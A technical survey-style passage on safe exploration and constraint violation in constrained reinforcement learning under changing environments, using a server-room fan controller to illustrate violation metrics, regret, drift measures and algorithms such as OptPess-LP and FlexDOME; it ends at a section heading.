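# Safe exploration and constraint violations during online reinforcement learning in changing environments

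## How safety limits, exploration and environmental change are defined and measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. It picks actions using a rule, the policy, and learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. The agent does not know in advance which actions earn high rewards, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. Safe exploration means doing this without breaking limits on what may happen to a machine, a building or a patient. This is harder when the surroundings change during learning, because an action that was harmless in earlier trials may cause harm under the new conditions.

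A controller for the fans in a server room will serve as the example. Every hour it reads the temperature and sets the fans to low or high speed. Low speed uses less electricity, and the reward is the electricity saved. The room should stay below 27 °C, though the operator tolerates up to two hours a day above that. At the start, the controller has no data on how fast the room heats up. The direct way to find out whether low speed is enough on a given afternoon is to try it and read the thermometer, but sometimes it is not enough and the servers overheat. Some months later, the owner installs more servers, which makes all the controller's data on low speed out of date.

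### The constrained decision problem and its limits

The usual model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "constrained" means that the agent faces a separate cost besides the reward. Learning runs in episodes of $H$ steps (here, days of 24 hours), and the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

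$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \alpha .$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $r_h$ is the reward, $c_h$ is the cost and $\alpha$ is the threshold. In the server room, the cost is 1 for each hour above 27 °C and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 2. Some authors instead require an expected "utility" to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

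Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied the case in which the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, so it can only estimate from what it has seen whether a policy meets the limit. They also stress that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Suppose that running the fans low all day produces four hot hours and running them high produces none. A controller that tosses a coin each morning to choose between low and high averages two hot hours a day, exactly the threshold, and uses less electricity than one that always runs the fans high.

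The coin also shows how loose a limit on the expected total is, since half of all days now have four hot hours. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven common ways of writing a limit. The expected total is popular, they explain, because the cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward, and the two combine easily. A stricter alternative limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

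$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big[\text{at least one } s_h \text{ is unsafe}\big]\le \xi .$$

With $\xi$ at 5%, the coin-tossing controller far exceeds the limit because it overheats the room on 50% of days. Such limits are hard to optimise directly, so most work replaces them with something easier, usually a limit on the expected number of hot hours. The probability of at least one hot hour can never exceed this number, so keeping it under 0.05 also keeps the probability under 5%. However, the substitute limit can reject controllers that meet the original one. For example, a controller that causes ten hot hours on one day in fifty has only a 2% chance of overheating the room on any given day, but its expected number of hot hours is 0.2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this substitution into the cost function and finds that meeting the substitute limit guarantees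 meeting the original one when later steps count as much as earlier ones. If the method discounts later steps, the probability can exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the discounting weakens.

The strictest limit requires $c_h(s_h,a_h)$ to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one. Wachi and colleagues connect this form with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where one bad step can be irreversible. A milder version limits the mean cost of each action at each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version and also requires every state that a safe action can lead to to offer a safe action itself. The paper identifies safe actions by working backwards from the last step. For example, low fans at noon might hold the room at 26 °C for that hour but leave so much heat in the racks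 that even high fans cannot keep the room below 27 °C in the next hour, which makes low fans at noon unsafe under this definition. A change in how the room heats up can therefore make an action unsafe even though its cost in that hour is unchanged.

### Net and positive violation

A learner that explores will break the limit now and then, so theorists measure by how much. Let $x_k$ be the excess in episode $k$, that is, the expected cost of that episode's policy minus the threshold. Two totals over $K$ episodes are in use:

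$$\text{net violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_k,\qquad \text{positive violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,x_k).$$

Suppose the controller's policies on four successive days have expected hot hours of 5, 0, 3 and 0. Against a threshold of 2, the excesses are +3, −2, +1 and −2. The net violation is 3 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the controller appears to meet the limit even though it broke it on two of the four days. The positive violation counts only those two days and is 3 + 1 = 4.

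Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, generalize this example. They show that a learner that alternates between unsafe and overly safe policies can have a net violation of zero while being unsafe every second episode. Driving carefully today does not undo yesterday's crash. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, defend net violation by pointing to supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus in one period can make up for a shortfall in another. They also argue that an agent facing unknown and changing costs may be unable to meet the limit in every episode. The first argument holds for the systems they name but not for a burnt-out server. The second explains why a weak guarantee is easier to prove, but doesn't make the guarantee any safer. The measure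 remains common, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still sums the excesses before setting negative totals to zero.

Positive violation also has a limitation, because it counts expected costs rather than actual ones. The coin-tossing controller has an expected cost of exactly 2 every day, so its positive violation is always zero, although the room has four hot hours on half of all days. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain why they nevertheless use expected costs. (A multi-armed bandit, or MAB, is a decision problem with actions but no changing state.) If they counted actual costs, even the best permissible strategy would accumulate violation in proportion to time. A small positive violation therefore means that most policies were acceptable on average, but it does not measure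 how bad individual days were.

Theorists call a total sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If total positive violation over $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{K}$, it is at most 10 after 100 episodes and at most 100 after 10,000, so the bound on the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01. It also follows that at most 100 of the 10,000 episodes can have exceeded the threshold by an hour or more. The bound doesn't restrict when those episodes occur, and they may well be consecutive.

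### Static and dynamic regret

A controller that runs the fans high for ever is safe and useless, so a guarantee on violation needs a companion on reward. Regret is the reward that the learner lost in comparison with some benchmark. Write $V_k(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ for the policy that the agent used. Static regret compares it with $\pi^{*}$, the best single policy in hindsight, and dynamic regret with $\pi_k^{*}$, the best safe policy of each episode:

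$$\text{static}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_k(\pi^{*})-V_k(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \text{dynamic}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_k(\pi_k^{*})-V_k(\pi_k)\big).$$

Without safety limits, the dynamic benchmark is always at least as demanding as the single-policy benchmark, since a policy that can change over time can do anything a fixed one can. With safety limits, the single-policy benchmark may be more demanding, depending on how "safe" is defined. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) let the single policy satisfy the limit on average over all episodes but require the dynamic benchmark to satisfy it in each one. They note that the single policy can then do arbitrarily better.

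Suppose low fans save 10 units a day and high fans save 4. Over 50 winter days, low fans cause no hot hours, but over the next 50 summer days they cause four a day. Running low fans throughout averages two hot hours a day, so it counts as safe on average, and it saves 1,000 units. The dynamic benchmark runs low fans in winter, saving 500 units, and chooses between low and high by coin toss in summer, saving an average of 7 units a day, or 350, for a total of 850. A controller that did the same would have a dynamic regret of zero but a static regret of 150, only because it did not use winter's unused allowance of hot hours in summer. Regret figures from papers with different benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

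Regret can be negative, because an unsafe policy often earns more than any safe one. In the summer example above, running the fans on low earns 3 units a day more than the best safe policy. Low regret therefore means little unless constraint violation is reported with it. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) cites earlier work showing that no method can bound dynamic regret in the worst case without some assumption about how the environment changes.

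### Kinds of change and two ways to measure them

Drift here means any change over time in the dynamics, rewards or costs the agent faces. It may be abrupt, as when new servers go live, or gradual, as when dust clogs a filter over several months. It may also recur, as summer heat does, and an agent that kept its records from last July could use them again. The costs can change while the dynamics stay the same. If the owner buys hardware that tolerates only 25 °C, the fans and temperatures behave as before, but hours that used to be harmless now count as violations. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour from its test environment. That limit is far too high for off-road driving and can be dangerously low on a motorway.

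The cause of the drift also matters. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates changes that happen regardless of the agent from those the agent causes, with a hybrid category for mixtures. Weather is in the first group, while wear on the fan bearings is in the second, where exploration itself causes drift. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) classifies changes by which component changes, when it changes, and what evidence of the change the agent receives, and warns that methods don't carry over from one class to another. For example, keeping every past observation may work well while rewards shift slowly but do harm once the effect of an action reverses overnight.

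Efroni and colleagues call costs "non-stationary" when they depend on the step within an episode, for example when costs at noon differ from those at midnight. The same rules still govern every episode, so this is not drift in the sense used here.

To prove anything about drift, theorists need a number for its size. The variation budget adds up the changes from each episode to the next. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, define the part of it that belongs to the constraint as

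$$B_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\big|c_{k,h}(s,a)-c_{k+1,h}(s,a)\big| .$$

They define matching terms for the rewards and the transition probabilities, and the full budget is the sum of the three terms. Ding and Lavaei use a similar budget and add a separate one for how much the best policy changes, because neither budget can be inferred from the other. For example, a tiny change in cost can switch the best policy from one action to another.

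Corruption instead measures how far each episode lies from one fixed reference environment. For a single limit, and with $\bar c_k$ for the average costs in episode $k$, the definition of Stradi and colleagues in their 2024 paper amounts to

$$C_c=\min_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{h,s,a}\big|\bar c_{k,h}(s,a)-c_{h}(s,a)\big| .$$

Taking the minimum makes the reference whichever fixed cost table best fits the whole run. They compute the same quantity for the rewards and take the larger of the two. This corruption measure leaves out the transition probabilities, which their model holds constant, so it does not detect when a room starts to heat up faster.

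Now take the mean cost of one action, in one state at one step, over 1,000 episodes, and leave everything else unchanged.

| Path of the cost over 1,000 episodes | Variation budget | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway | 0.6 | 300 |
| Rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | about 200 |
| Switches from 0.2 to 0.8 after ten episodes | 0.6 | 6 |
| Alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 every episode | 99.9 | 50 |

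In the first row, the cost changes once, by 0.6, so the variation budget is 0.6. Any reference from 0.2 to 0.8 gives the lowest corruption. With a reference of 0.2, the first 500 episodes match exactly and the other 500 are each off by 0.6, for a total of 300. In the second row, the small steps add up to a variation budget of 0.8. The best reference is the midpoint, 0.5, and the episodes differ from it by 0.2 on average, compared with 0.3 in the first row. The steady rise is therefore a larger change than the switch by variation budget, but a smaller one by corruption. Corruption also depends heavily on timing. In the third row, the switch comes near the start and adds almost no corruption, because nearly the whole run takes place in the new conditions.

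The two measures also treat the breadth of a change differently. If the midway switch affected fifty state-action pairs at that step, the variation budget would stay at 0.6 because it takes the maximum over pairs, but the corruption would rise to 15,000 because it takes the sum. A guarantee stated in one measure may be informative about a change for which a guarantee in the other is not. For example, a permanent switch halfway through a run adds corruption in proportion to the run's length, so any bound that grows in proportion to corruption is uninformative there.

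Both fail when drift never slows down. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) points out that if the change per step stays above some fixed size, the total change grows in proportion to time, and so does the regret of even the best method. The steady rise in the table avoids this only because a longer run would make it slower, whereas the rate at which a filter clogs doesn't depend on the length of the experiment.

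### Estimates, margins and prices

An agent estimates the cost of an action from a sample, and a confidence interval bounds how far the sample average may lie from the true value. For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ after $n$ observations, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. If 10 out of 50 afternoon hours with low fans were hot, the interval at $\delta$ = 0.05 is 0.20 ± 0.19. Then the new servers arrive and the true rate jumps to 0.8. After ten more such hours, eight of them hot, the overall average is 0.30 and the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. This interval is narrower but excludes the true rate, because the formula assumes that all sixty observations come from the same conditions. A restart, which discards old data at set intervals, would at best leave the last ten hours and an interval from 0.37 upwards,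 which contains the true rate but is too wide to be of much use. Stradi and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, keep the old data and widen the interval by a term proportional to the corruption, which requires the agent to have a figure for the corruption.

An agent can act on such an interval optimistically, by assuming the favourable end, or pessimistically, by assuming the unfavourable end. With rewards, optimism drives exploration, since an action with few trials has a wide interval and so looks attractive. With costs, optimism can permit actions that break the limit. Suppose the limit is a 25% chance of a hot hour. The 50 original observations give an interval from 0.01 to 0.39, so an optimistic agent may run the fans low and a pessimistic one may not. The pessimistic agent would need something like 20 hot hours in 200 before the upper end fell to 0.20, but it can't collect those observations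 without running the fans low. As Zuo and colleagues note, methods that keep every step within its limit with high probability begin with actions or policies already known to be safe. Their own method has no such starting point, so it is optimistic about costs and allows some violations while it learns. Under drift, pessimism gives less protection, because even the unfavourable end of an outdated interval may be far too favourable.

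The strict feasibility margin is the distance between the threshold and the expected cost of the safest available policy. If two hot hours are permitted and always running the fans high gives none, the margin is 2. In a heatwave the same policy might give 1.9 hot hours, leaving a margin of 0.1. Most of the theory assumes Slater's condition, which requires the margin to be above zero. In a changing environment the assumption has to cover every episode, and papers differ in how they extend it. Ding and Lavaei allow a different safe policy in each episode, as long as the agent knows a single margin that holds in all of them. Stradi and colleagues, in the bandit paper, require a single strategy that is strictly safe in all rounds. This much stronger assumption is plausible for fans that can always run high, but less so for a car, because no one speed is safe on every road.

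A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the excess cost, and after each episode it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,x_k\big),$$

where $x_k$ is the excess and $\eta$ a small step size. The price rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it meets it. Start at zero with $\eta$ = 0.1 and feed in the four days from before, +3, −2, +1 and −2. The price goes to 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and back to 0. After two violations in four days it stands where it began, so in this run it has recorded net violation and nothing else. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the net total for their methods of this type. Müller and colleagues trace the weakness to the method itself, which swings around the solution and settles only on average; they obtained a bound on positive violation by adding a term that damps the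 swings, for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. The margin enters here as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the ideal price is at most $H$ divided by the margin, which for a day of 24 steps is 12 with a margin of 2 and 240 with a margin of 0.1. A price also takes time to build. If low fans suddenly cause an excess of 3 hours a day, and the controller gives them up only at a price of 3, it needs ten days and 30 excess hot hours to get there.

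### Finding out that something has changed

In those ten days the controller receives the evidence because it is running the fans low and the thermometer shows the result. Often it would not, because in most of the settings above the agent observes costs only for the states and actions it visits, which the literature calls bandit feedback. With full feedback it would learn the cost of every action, taken or not, after each round, but few physical systems offer that.

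In bandit problems without safety limits, a good learner tries inferior actions less and less often. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that this is too rare to notice when one of them improves. Methods that detect changes therefore usually add forced exploration, taking every action at regular intervals regardless of its past results. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) finds that without forced exploration, waiting for enough samples to detect a change can take up a fixed share of the whole run, even though the number of samples needed by the detectors it studies grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

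Forced exploration loses only a little reward when a wrong action merely earns less, but under a safety limit each forced trial may itself be a violation. If the controller stops running the fans low on hot afternoons, it will never learn that a new air conditioner has made this harmless. If it tests low fans every week, one of those tests may fall in the week after new servers arrive, when running the fans low causes an accident.

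A controller can detect a change without trying the dangerous action if another signal reveals it. The 2019 paper notes that in earlier work all actions change at the same moment, so a controller could detect the change by monitoring a safe action. Tomashevskiy describes limits that depend on a context variable, such as the type of road or the weather. In the server room, the power draw of the racks would provide a similar signal before any hour turned hot. Such a signal helps only if it varies with the danger, and data from before the change can't show whether it still does afterward.

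## A learner with no violations in a fixed environment, and how change defeats it

In an environment that never changes, a learner can explore without ever running a policy that breaks its limit. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for an agent that knows how its actions move it between states but not what the states cost. Their example is a Mars rover whose engineers understand how it drives but don't know which patches of ground are hazardous. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, dropped the assumption of known dynamics. Their first algorithm needs a safe policy to start from, and their second needs only the expected cost of one.

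### Exploring outward from a safe policy

The first algorithm, OptPess-LP, takes as input a policy $\pi^0$ that stays strictly below the threshold $\alpha$, together with its expected cost $c^0$. In the server room, $\pi^0$ could be "always high", which costs 0 hot hours a day against a threshold of 2. Before each episode, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It averages all past observations to estimate the reward, the cost and the transition probabilities for every state, action and step. After $n$ visits, the half-width of each estimate is $\beta=\sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z$ grows with the logarithm of the problem's size and of the number of episodes.
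2. It raises each estimated reward by a bonus, which is the optimistic part, and each estimated cost by a surcharge of $(1+HS)\beta$, which is the pessimistic part. $S$ is the number of states. One $\beta$ covers the error in the cost itself, and the other $HS\beta$ covers the effect of wrong transition probabilities on all later costs.
3. It works out the pessimistic cost of $\pi^0$. If this is at or above the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\alpha$, it runs $\pi^0$ again to collect more data.
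4. Otherwise it takes all policies with a pessimistic cost of at most $\alpha$ and uses linear programming to find the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The set of allowed policies can widen gradually because policies can choose actions at random. Consider a single decision with an expected-cost limit of 0.2, a fallback action with zero cost and an untried action whose cost is at most 1. The learner may at first take the untried action with probability 20%. After 50 trials with a mean cost of 0.10, the upper end of a 99% Hoeffding interval is 0.33, and the permitted probability rises to 61%. If the mean stays at 0.10, the upper end reaches 0.20 after 265 trials, and the learner may take the new action every time. As long as the interval contains the true mean cost, the expected cost never exceeds 0.2.

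The theorem for OptPess-LP assumes finitely many states and actions, noise without heavy tails, and an agent that knows $\pi^0$ and at least an upper bound on its cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy then has an expected cost of at most $\alpha$, and the static regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\alpha-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\alpha-c^0)^2,\ \alpha-c^0\}}\right),$$

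where $A$ is the number of actions and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The learner pays for its safety in reward, and it pays more when the margin $\alpha-c^0$ is small. If a heatwave cuts the margin from 2 hot hours to 0.1, the first term grows 20-fold and the second 200-fold. The second term mostly reflects the time that the algorithm spends repeating $\pi^0$.

That time can be extremely long. In a simplified server room with two states, cool and hot, where running the fans on high always keeps it cool, the surcharge adds up to $24\times 49\times\beta$ a day. The algorithm moves on from "always high" only when this total falls below 1. With $\delta$ = 0.05 and $K$ = 100 million, this takes about 40 million days. Anyone using the method on a real machine would have to shrink the surcharge by hand, and the proof would no longer apply.

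Later work still requires a safe policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again gives the agent a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list. It explains the difficulty that, early in learning, the pessimistic estimates may make every policy look unsafe.

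### Knowing a safe cost but no safe policy

The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, covers an agent that knows some policy achieves $c^0$ but not which one. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and tightens the limit by an amount $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$, so in episode $k$ it aims for an expected cost of $\alpha-\epsilon_k$. At first $\epsilon_k$ is so large that no policy can meet the tightened limit. This doesn't stop the algorithm, because it can always compute the best policy for a given price. It estimates costs optimistically, and all its caution sits in the price update

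$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\hat V_k+\epsilon_k-\alpha\big),$$

where $\hat V_k$ is the estimated cost of the policy in episode $k$. Because of $\epsilon_k$, the price keeps rising even when the estimated cost is exactly at the threshold.

The second theorem gives a static regret that again grows like $\sqrt K$ and a net violation below a constant that doesn't depend on $K$, both with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant is large because it includes every episode until $\epsilon_k$ falls to half the margin, and the number of such episodes grows with the inverse square of the margin. The bound holds because the estimation errors add up to roughly $\sqrt K$, and the $\epsilon_k$ are chosen so that their sum grows just as fast and cancels the errors. Such a proof can only bound net violation, since overly safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

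*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) combines the same kind of shrinking margin with a different way of exploring. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, draws one before each episode and acts as if it were the true one. It does not need to know a safe policy in advance, only a cost level that some policy can achieve. Its net violation is also bounded, but only on average over its initial distribution of environments.

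### Letting the learner break the limit

Efroni and colleagues had accepted violations during learning and bounded their total. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, collects all environments consistent with the data so far and runs the policy that looks best in the most favourable one. Because it uses the lower end of each cost interval, the best safe policy always looks permissible (with high probability), so the algorithm always has a policy to run. It also tries untested actions straight away, including harmful ones. The positive violation is at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{SNH^4K})$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $K$, where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Quadrupling the number of episodes $K$ therefore doubles the main part of the bound.

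The difference from OptPess-LP comes mostly from what the agent knows beforehand. For limits that apply at every step, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, prove that an agent with no prior knowledge of safe actions can't avoid violations, and that their total must grow at least like $\sqrt{HK}$. They conclude that such an agent should explore aggressively at the start, because finding unsafe actions sooner makes all later episodes safer. This is sensible only if what the agent learns stays true. In a drifting environment, it would have to keep committing violations to relearn which actions are unsafe.

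### Why price-based learners swing, and how FlexDOME steadies them

Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weaker, net-only bound for their Lagrangian algorithms came from the method rather than from their proof. The earlier summer-day example shows what goes wrong. Low fans save 10 units and cause four hot hours, while high fans save 4 and cause none. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per hot hour, low fans score $10-4\lambda$ and high fans score 4, so low fans are better when $\lambda$ is below 1.5. If the penalty starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, low fans exceed the threshold by 2 hours, so the penalty rises by 0.2 a day and reaches 1.6 after eight days. The controller then switches to high fans, the penalty drops to 1.4, and the controller switches back the next day.

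From then on it alternates forever. The net violation stops growing, but the positive violation increases by 2 every other day. A smaller step size makes the price swing less, but the policy still flips between the same two extremes. The best safe policy chooses the fan speed by coin toss, but the controller always picks one speed outright unless the price is exactly 1.5. Algorithms that adjust the policy gradually can overshoot in a similar way. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that most guarantees for such methods therefore cover an average or mixture of policies, or net totals, rather than the agent's final policy.

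Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, present FlexDOME, an algorithm that damps the swings and uses a shrinking safety margin. FlexDOME adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the preferred policy changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier and mixes the two fan speeds when the multiplier is near 1.5. It also adds a penalty that pulls the multiplier towards zero and damps its movement. On its own, the penalty would leave a small permanent violation, because the multiplier settles where the excess equals the penalty's weight times the multiplier. With a weight of 0.1, the server room would run about 0.15 hot hours over the limit every day. The safety margin offsets this by making the algorithm aim below the threshold.

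Both the margin and the weight shrink like $t^{-1/6}$, where $t$ is the episode number. After an initial period, each of FlexDOME's margins must at least match the error of its own episode, a stricter requirement than in OptPess-PrimalDual, where only the sum of the margins had to exceed the sum of the errors. The slowest-shrinking errors, from estimation and from the penalty, also shrink like $t^{-1/6}$, so the margin can't shrink any faster.

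The theorem requires that a strictly safe policy exists, though the agent needn't know it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, FlexDOME's positive violation is then $\tilde O(1)$, so it grows at most logarithmically. Its regret, counted without letting good episodes cancel bad ones, is $\tilde O(K^{5/6})$. Earlier methods with a guarantee for the latest policy, by Müller and colleagues and by Kitamura and colleagues, had bounds on positive violation of order $K^{0.93}$ and $K^{6/7}$. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, these are about 380,000 and 140,000. However, FlexDOME's regret bound is 100,000 on the same scale, while methods whose guarantees cover only an average policy have bounds of 1,000 for both regret and violation. FlexDOME's near-constant violation bound also counts every episode of the initial period as a violation of the maximum size.

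Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, using five random seeds. Its violation per episode stayed near zero, while the total violations of two rival methods kept growing. When they removed the bonus and the penalty, the swings came back. But they had multiplied the safety margin by $10^{-5}$ to make the algorithm less cautious. A margin that shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/6}$ would need $10^{30}$ times as many episodes to shrink that far without the scaling. The experiments support the idea of a shrinking margin with damping, but they provide little evidence about the algorithm the theorem covers.

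### The step in the proof that needs a fixed environment

All these algorithms learn from averages over their whole history. Liu and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment. Picture a deck of $K$ cards for every combination of state, action and step, with each card showing a reward, a cost and a next state. One fixed environment has generated all the cards in advance, and on its $n$-th visit the agent turns over the $n$-th card. Hoeffding's inequality then says how far the average of the first $n$ cards can lie from the true value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the averages stay within their half-widths throughout learning (a related inequality handles part of the transition probabilities). In that case, every policy $\pi$ that OptPess-LP picks from its widened set satisfies

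$$\text{true cost of }\pi\ \le\ \text{pessimistic cost of }\pi\ \le\ \alpha .$$

The first inequality holds because the surcharge is at least as large as the possible error, and the second because the algorithm considers only such policies.

Now suppose that the environment changes halfway through the deck. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, since it also applies to independent observations with different means, but it now bounds the distance between the observed average and the average of the true costs over all past visits. The constraint's limit applies to today's cost, which the inequality no longer bounds. The pessimistic cost may therefore lie far below the true one, so the first inequality in the proof is no longer guaranteed.

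The fallback can fail as well, because the proof assumes that $\pi^0$ has cost $c^0$. After the owner installs more servers, even "always high" may overheat the room. The bad readings raise the estimated cost of $\pi^0$. Once the estimate passes the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\alpha$, the algorithm's rule is to run only $\pi^0$, so evidence that the fallback has become unsafe locks the algorithm into using it.

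FlexDOME also responds to change more slowly over time, because its step size shrinks like $t^{-5/6}$. By episode 1,000,000 it is $10^{-5}$. The price rise that took ten days in the earlier example, with a constant step size of 0.1, would now take more than 100,000 days. FlexDOME can handle thresholds that vary at random from one observation to the next, but only if they always come from the same distribution. Small steps and small margins are harmless when there is nothing new to learn, and the theorem assumes that the learner eventually reaches that point.

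### How long stale data keep an unsafe action in use

A small calculation shows how much damage old data can do. Consider a single action with a limit of 0.2 on its own mean cost, so that mixing it with a safer action doesn't help. The learner allows the action as long as the upper end of a 99% Hoeffding interval is at most 0.2. It has 1,000 trials with a mean cost of 0.10. The half-width is 0.051 and the upper end 0.151, so the action is allowed. Then the true cost jumps to 0.40. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace each new cost by its mean. After $m$ more trials, the upper end is

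$$\frac{100+0.4\,m}{1000+m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2\,(1000+m)}} .$$

The upper end of the interval passes 0.2 only after 217 trials. Each trial exceeds the limit by 0.2, for a total excess of about 43. Even then, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.20, well below the true cost of 0.40. If the learner kept taking the action, the interval would contain the true cost again only after about 33,000 trials. An optimistic learner such as OptCMDP would take the action for longer, because it stops only when the lower end of the interval passes 0.2. On the same data, this takes about 850 trials, for a total excess of 170.

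A longer safe record lengthens the delay. With 10,000 trials before the jump, the pessimistic learner needs 4,036 more trials to react, and the excess is about 807. For long records, the delay approaches half the length of the record. If a learner takes this action in each of $K$ episodes and the jump comes halfway through, its positive violation is therefore about $0.05K$. A learner guaranteed zero violation in a fixed environment can thus incur violation that grows in proportion to $K$ after a single change that adds only 0.3 to the variation budget.

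The obvious remedy is to forget. Suppose that the learner keeps only the last $w$ trials of the action. After $m$ trials at the new cost, the upper end of its interval is $0.1+0.3\,m/w+\sqrt{\ln 200/(2w)}$, and the results look like this:

| Trials kept | Highest mean cost the learner can allow | Trials after the jump until it stops | Summed excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,000 before the jump) | 0.149 | 217 | 43 |
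| Last 1,000 | 0.149 | 162 | 32 |
| Last 600 | 0.134 | 68 | 14 |
| Last 400 | 0.119 | 25 | 5 |
| Last 300 | 0.106 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Last 265 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Last 200 | 0.085 | never allowed | none |

With a memory of 400 trials, the learner stops after 25 violations instead of 217. With a memory of fewer than about 265 trials, the half-width is above 0.1, and the learner could never have approved the action, however harmless it was. A shorter memory lets a learner withdraw permission sooner, but also makes it slower to grant permission or unable to grant it at all.

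This reduces reward even if nothing changes. The best policy in a constrained problem often uses the whole allowance, as the coin-tossing controller does. A learner with a memory of 400 trials can't approve any action with a mean cost above 0.119, so it gives up the reward from actions between 0.119 and 0.2. More time doesn't help, because its interval never narrows. Approving an action with a mean cost of 0.15 would require about 1,060 trials in memory. In a fixed environment, a learner that keeps all its data would collect enough trials to approve it, which is how OptPess-LP achieves sublinear regret.

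Short memories also raise false alarms, which don't appear in the table because it uses mean costs. If each trial costs either 0 or 1, a learner with a memory of 400 has a probability of about 10%, at any given moment, of finding the upper end of its interval above 0.2 even though the true cost is still 0.10. With a memory of 300, the probability is more than a third. A false alarm can be permanent, because the learner then stops taking the action and gets no more data on it.

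The rule is less severe if the limit applies to an expected total, as in the algorithms of Liu and colleagues, because the learner can then mix the action with the fallback. With a fallback that has zero cost and 100 trials in memory, it may take the action 76% of the time, so it loses some of the reward instead of all of it. But after the jump, the mixture has an expected cost of 0.30 and breaks the limit too.

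If its memory is measured in time instead of trials, the learner can also lose permission to take an action because it hasn't taken it often enough. A learner that keeps the last 400 episodes must have taken the action in at least 265 of them to be allowed to take it again. It would lose permission every winter for an action that is useful only in summer.

How much data the learner should keep depends on how often the environment changes, which it usually doesn't know. If the cost of this action changes more than once every 265 trials, any memory long enough for the learner to approve the action will also contain outdated data. Restarting at set intervals doesn't remove the 265-trial minimum, because after each restart a learner that isn't permitted to mix needs 265 new trials of an action it isn't yet allowed to take.

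## Constraints that change arbitrarily: an impossibility result and bounds that grow with the change

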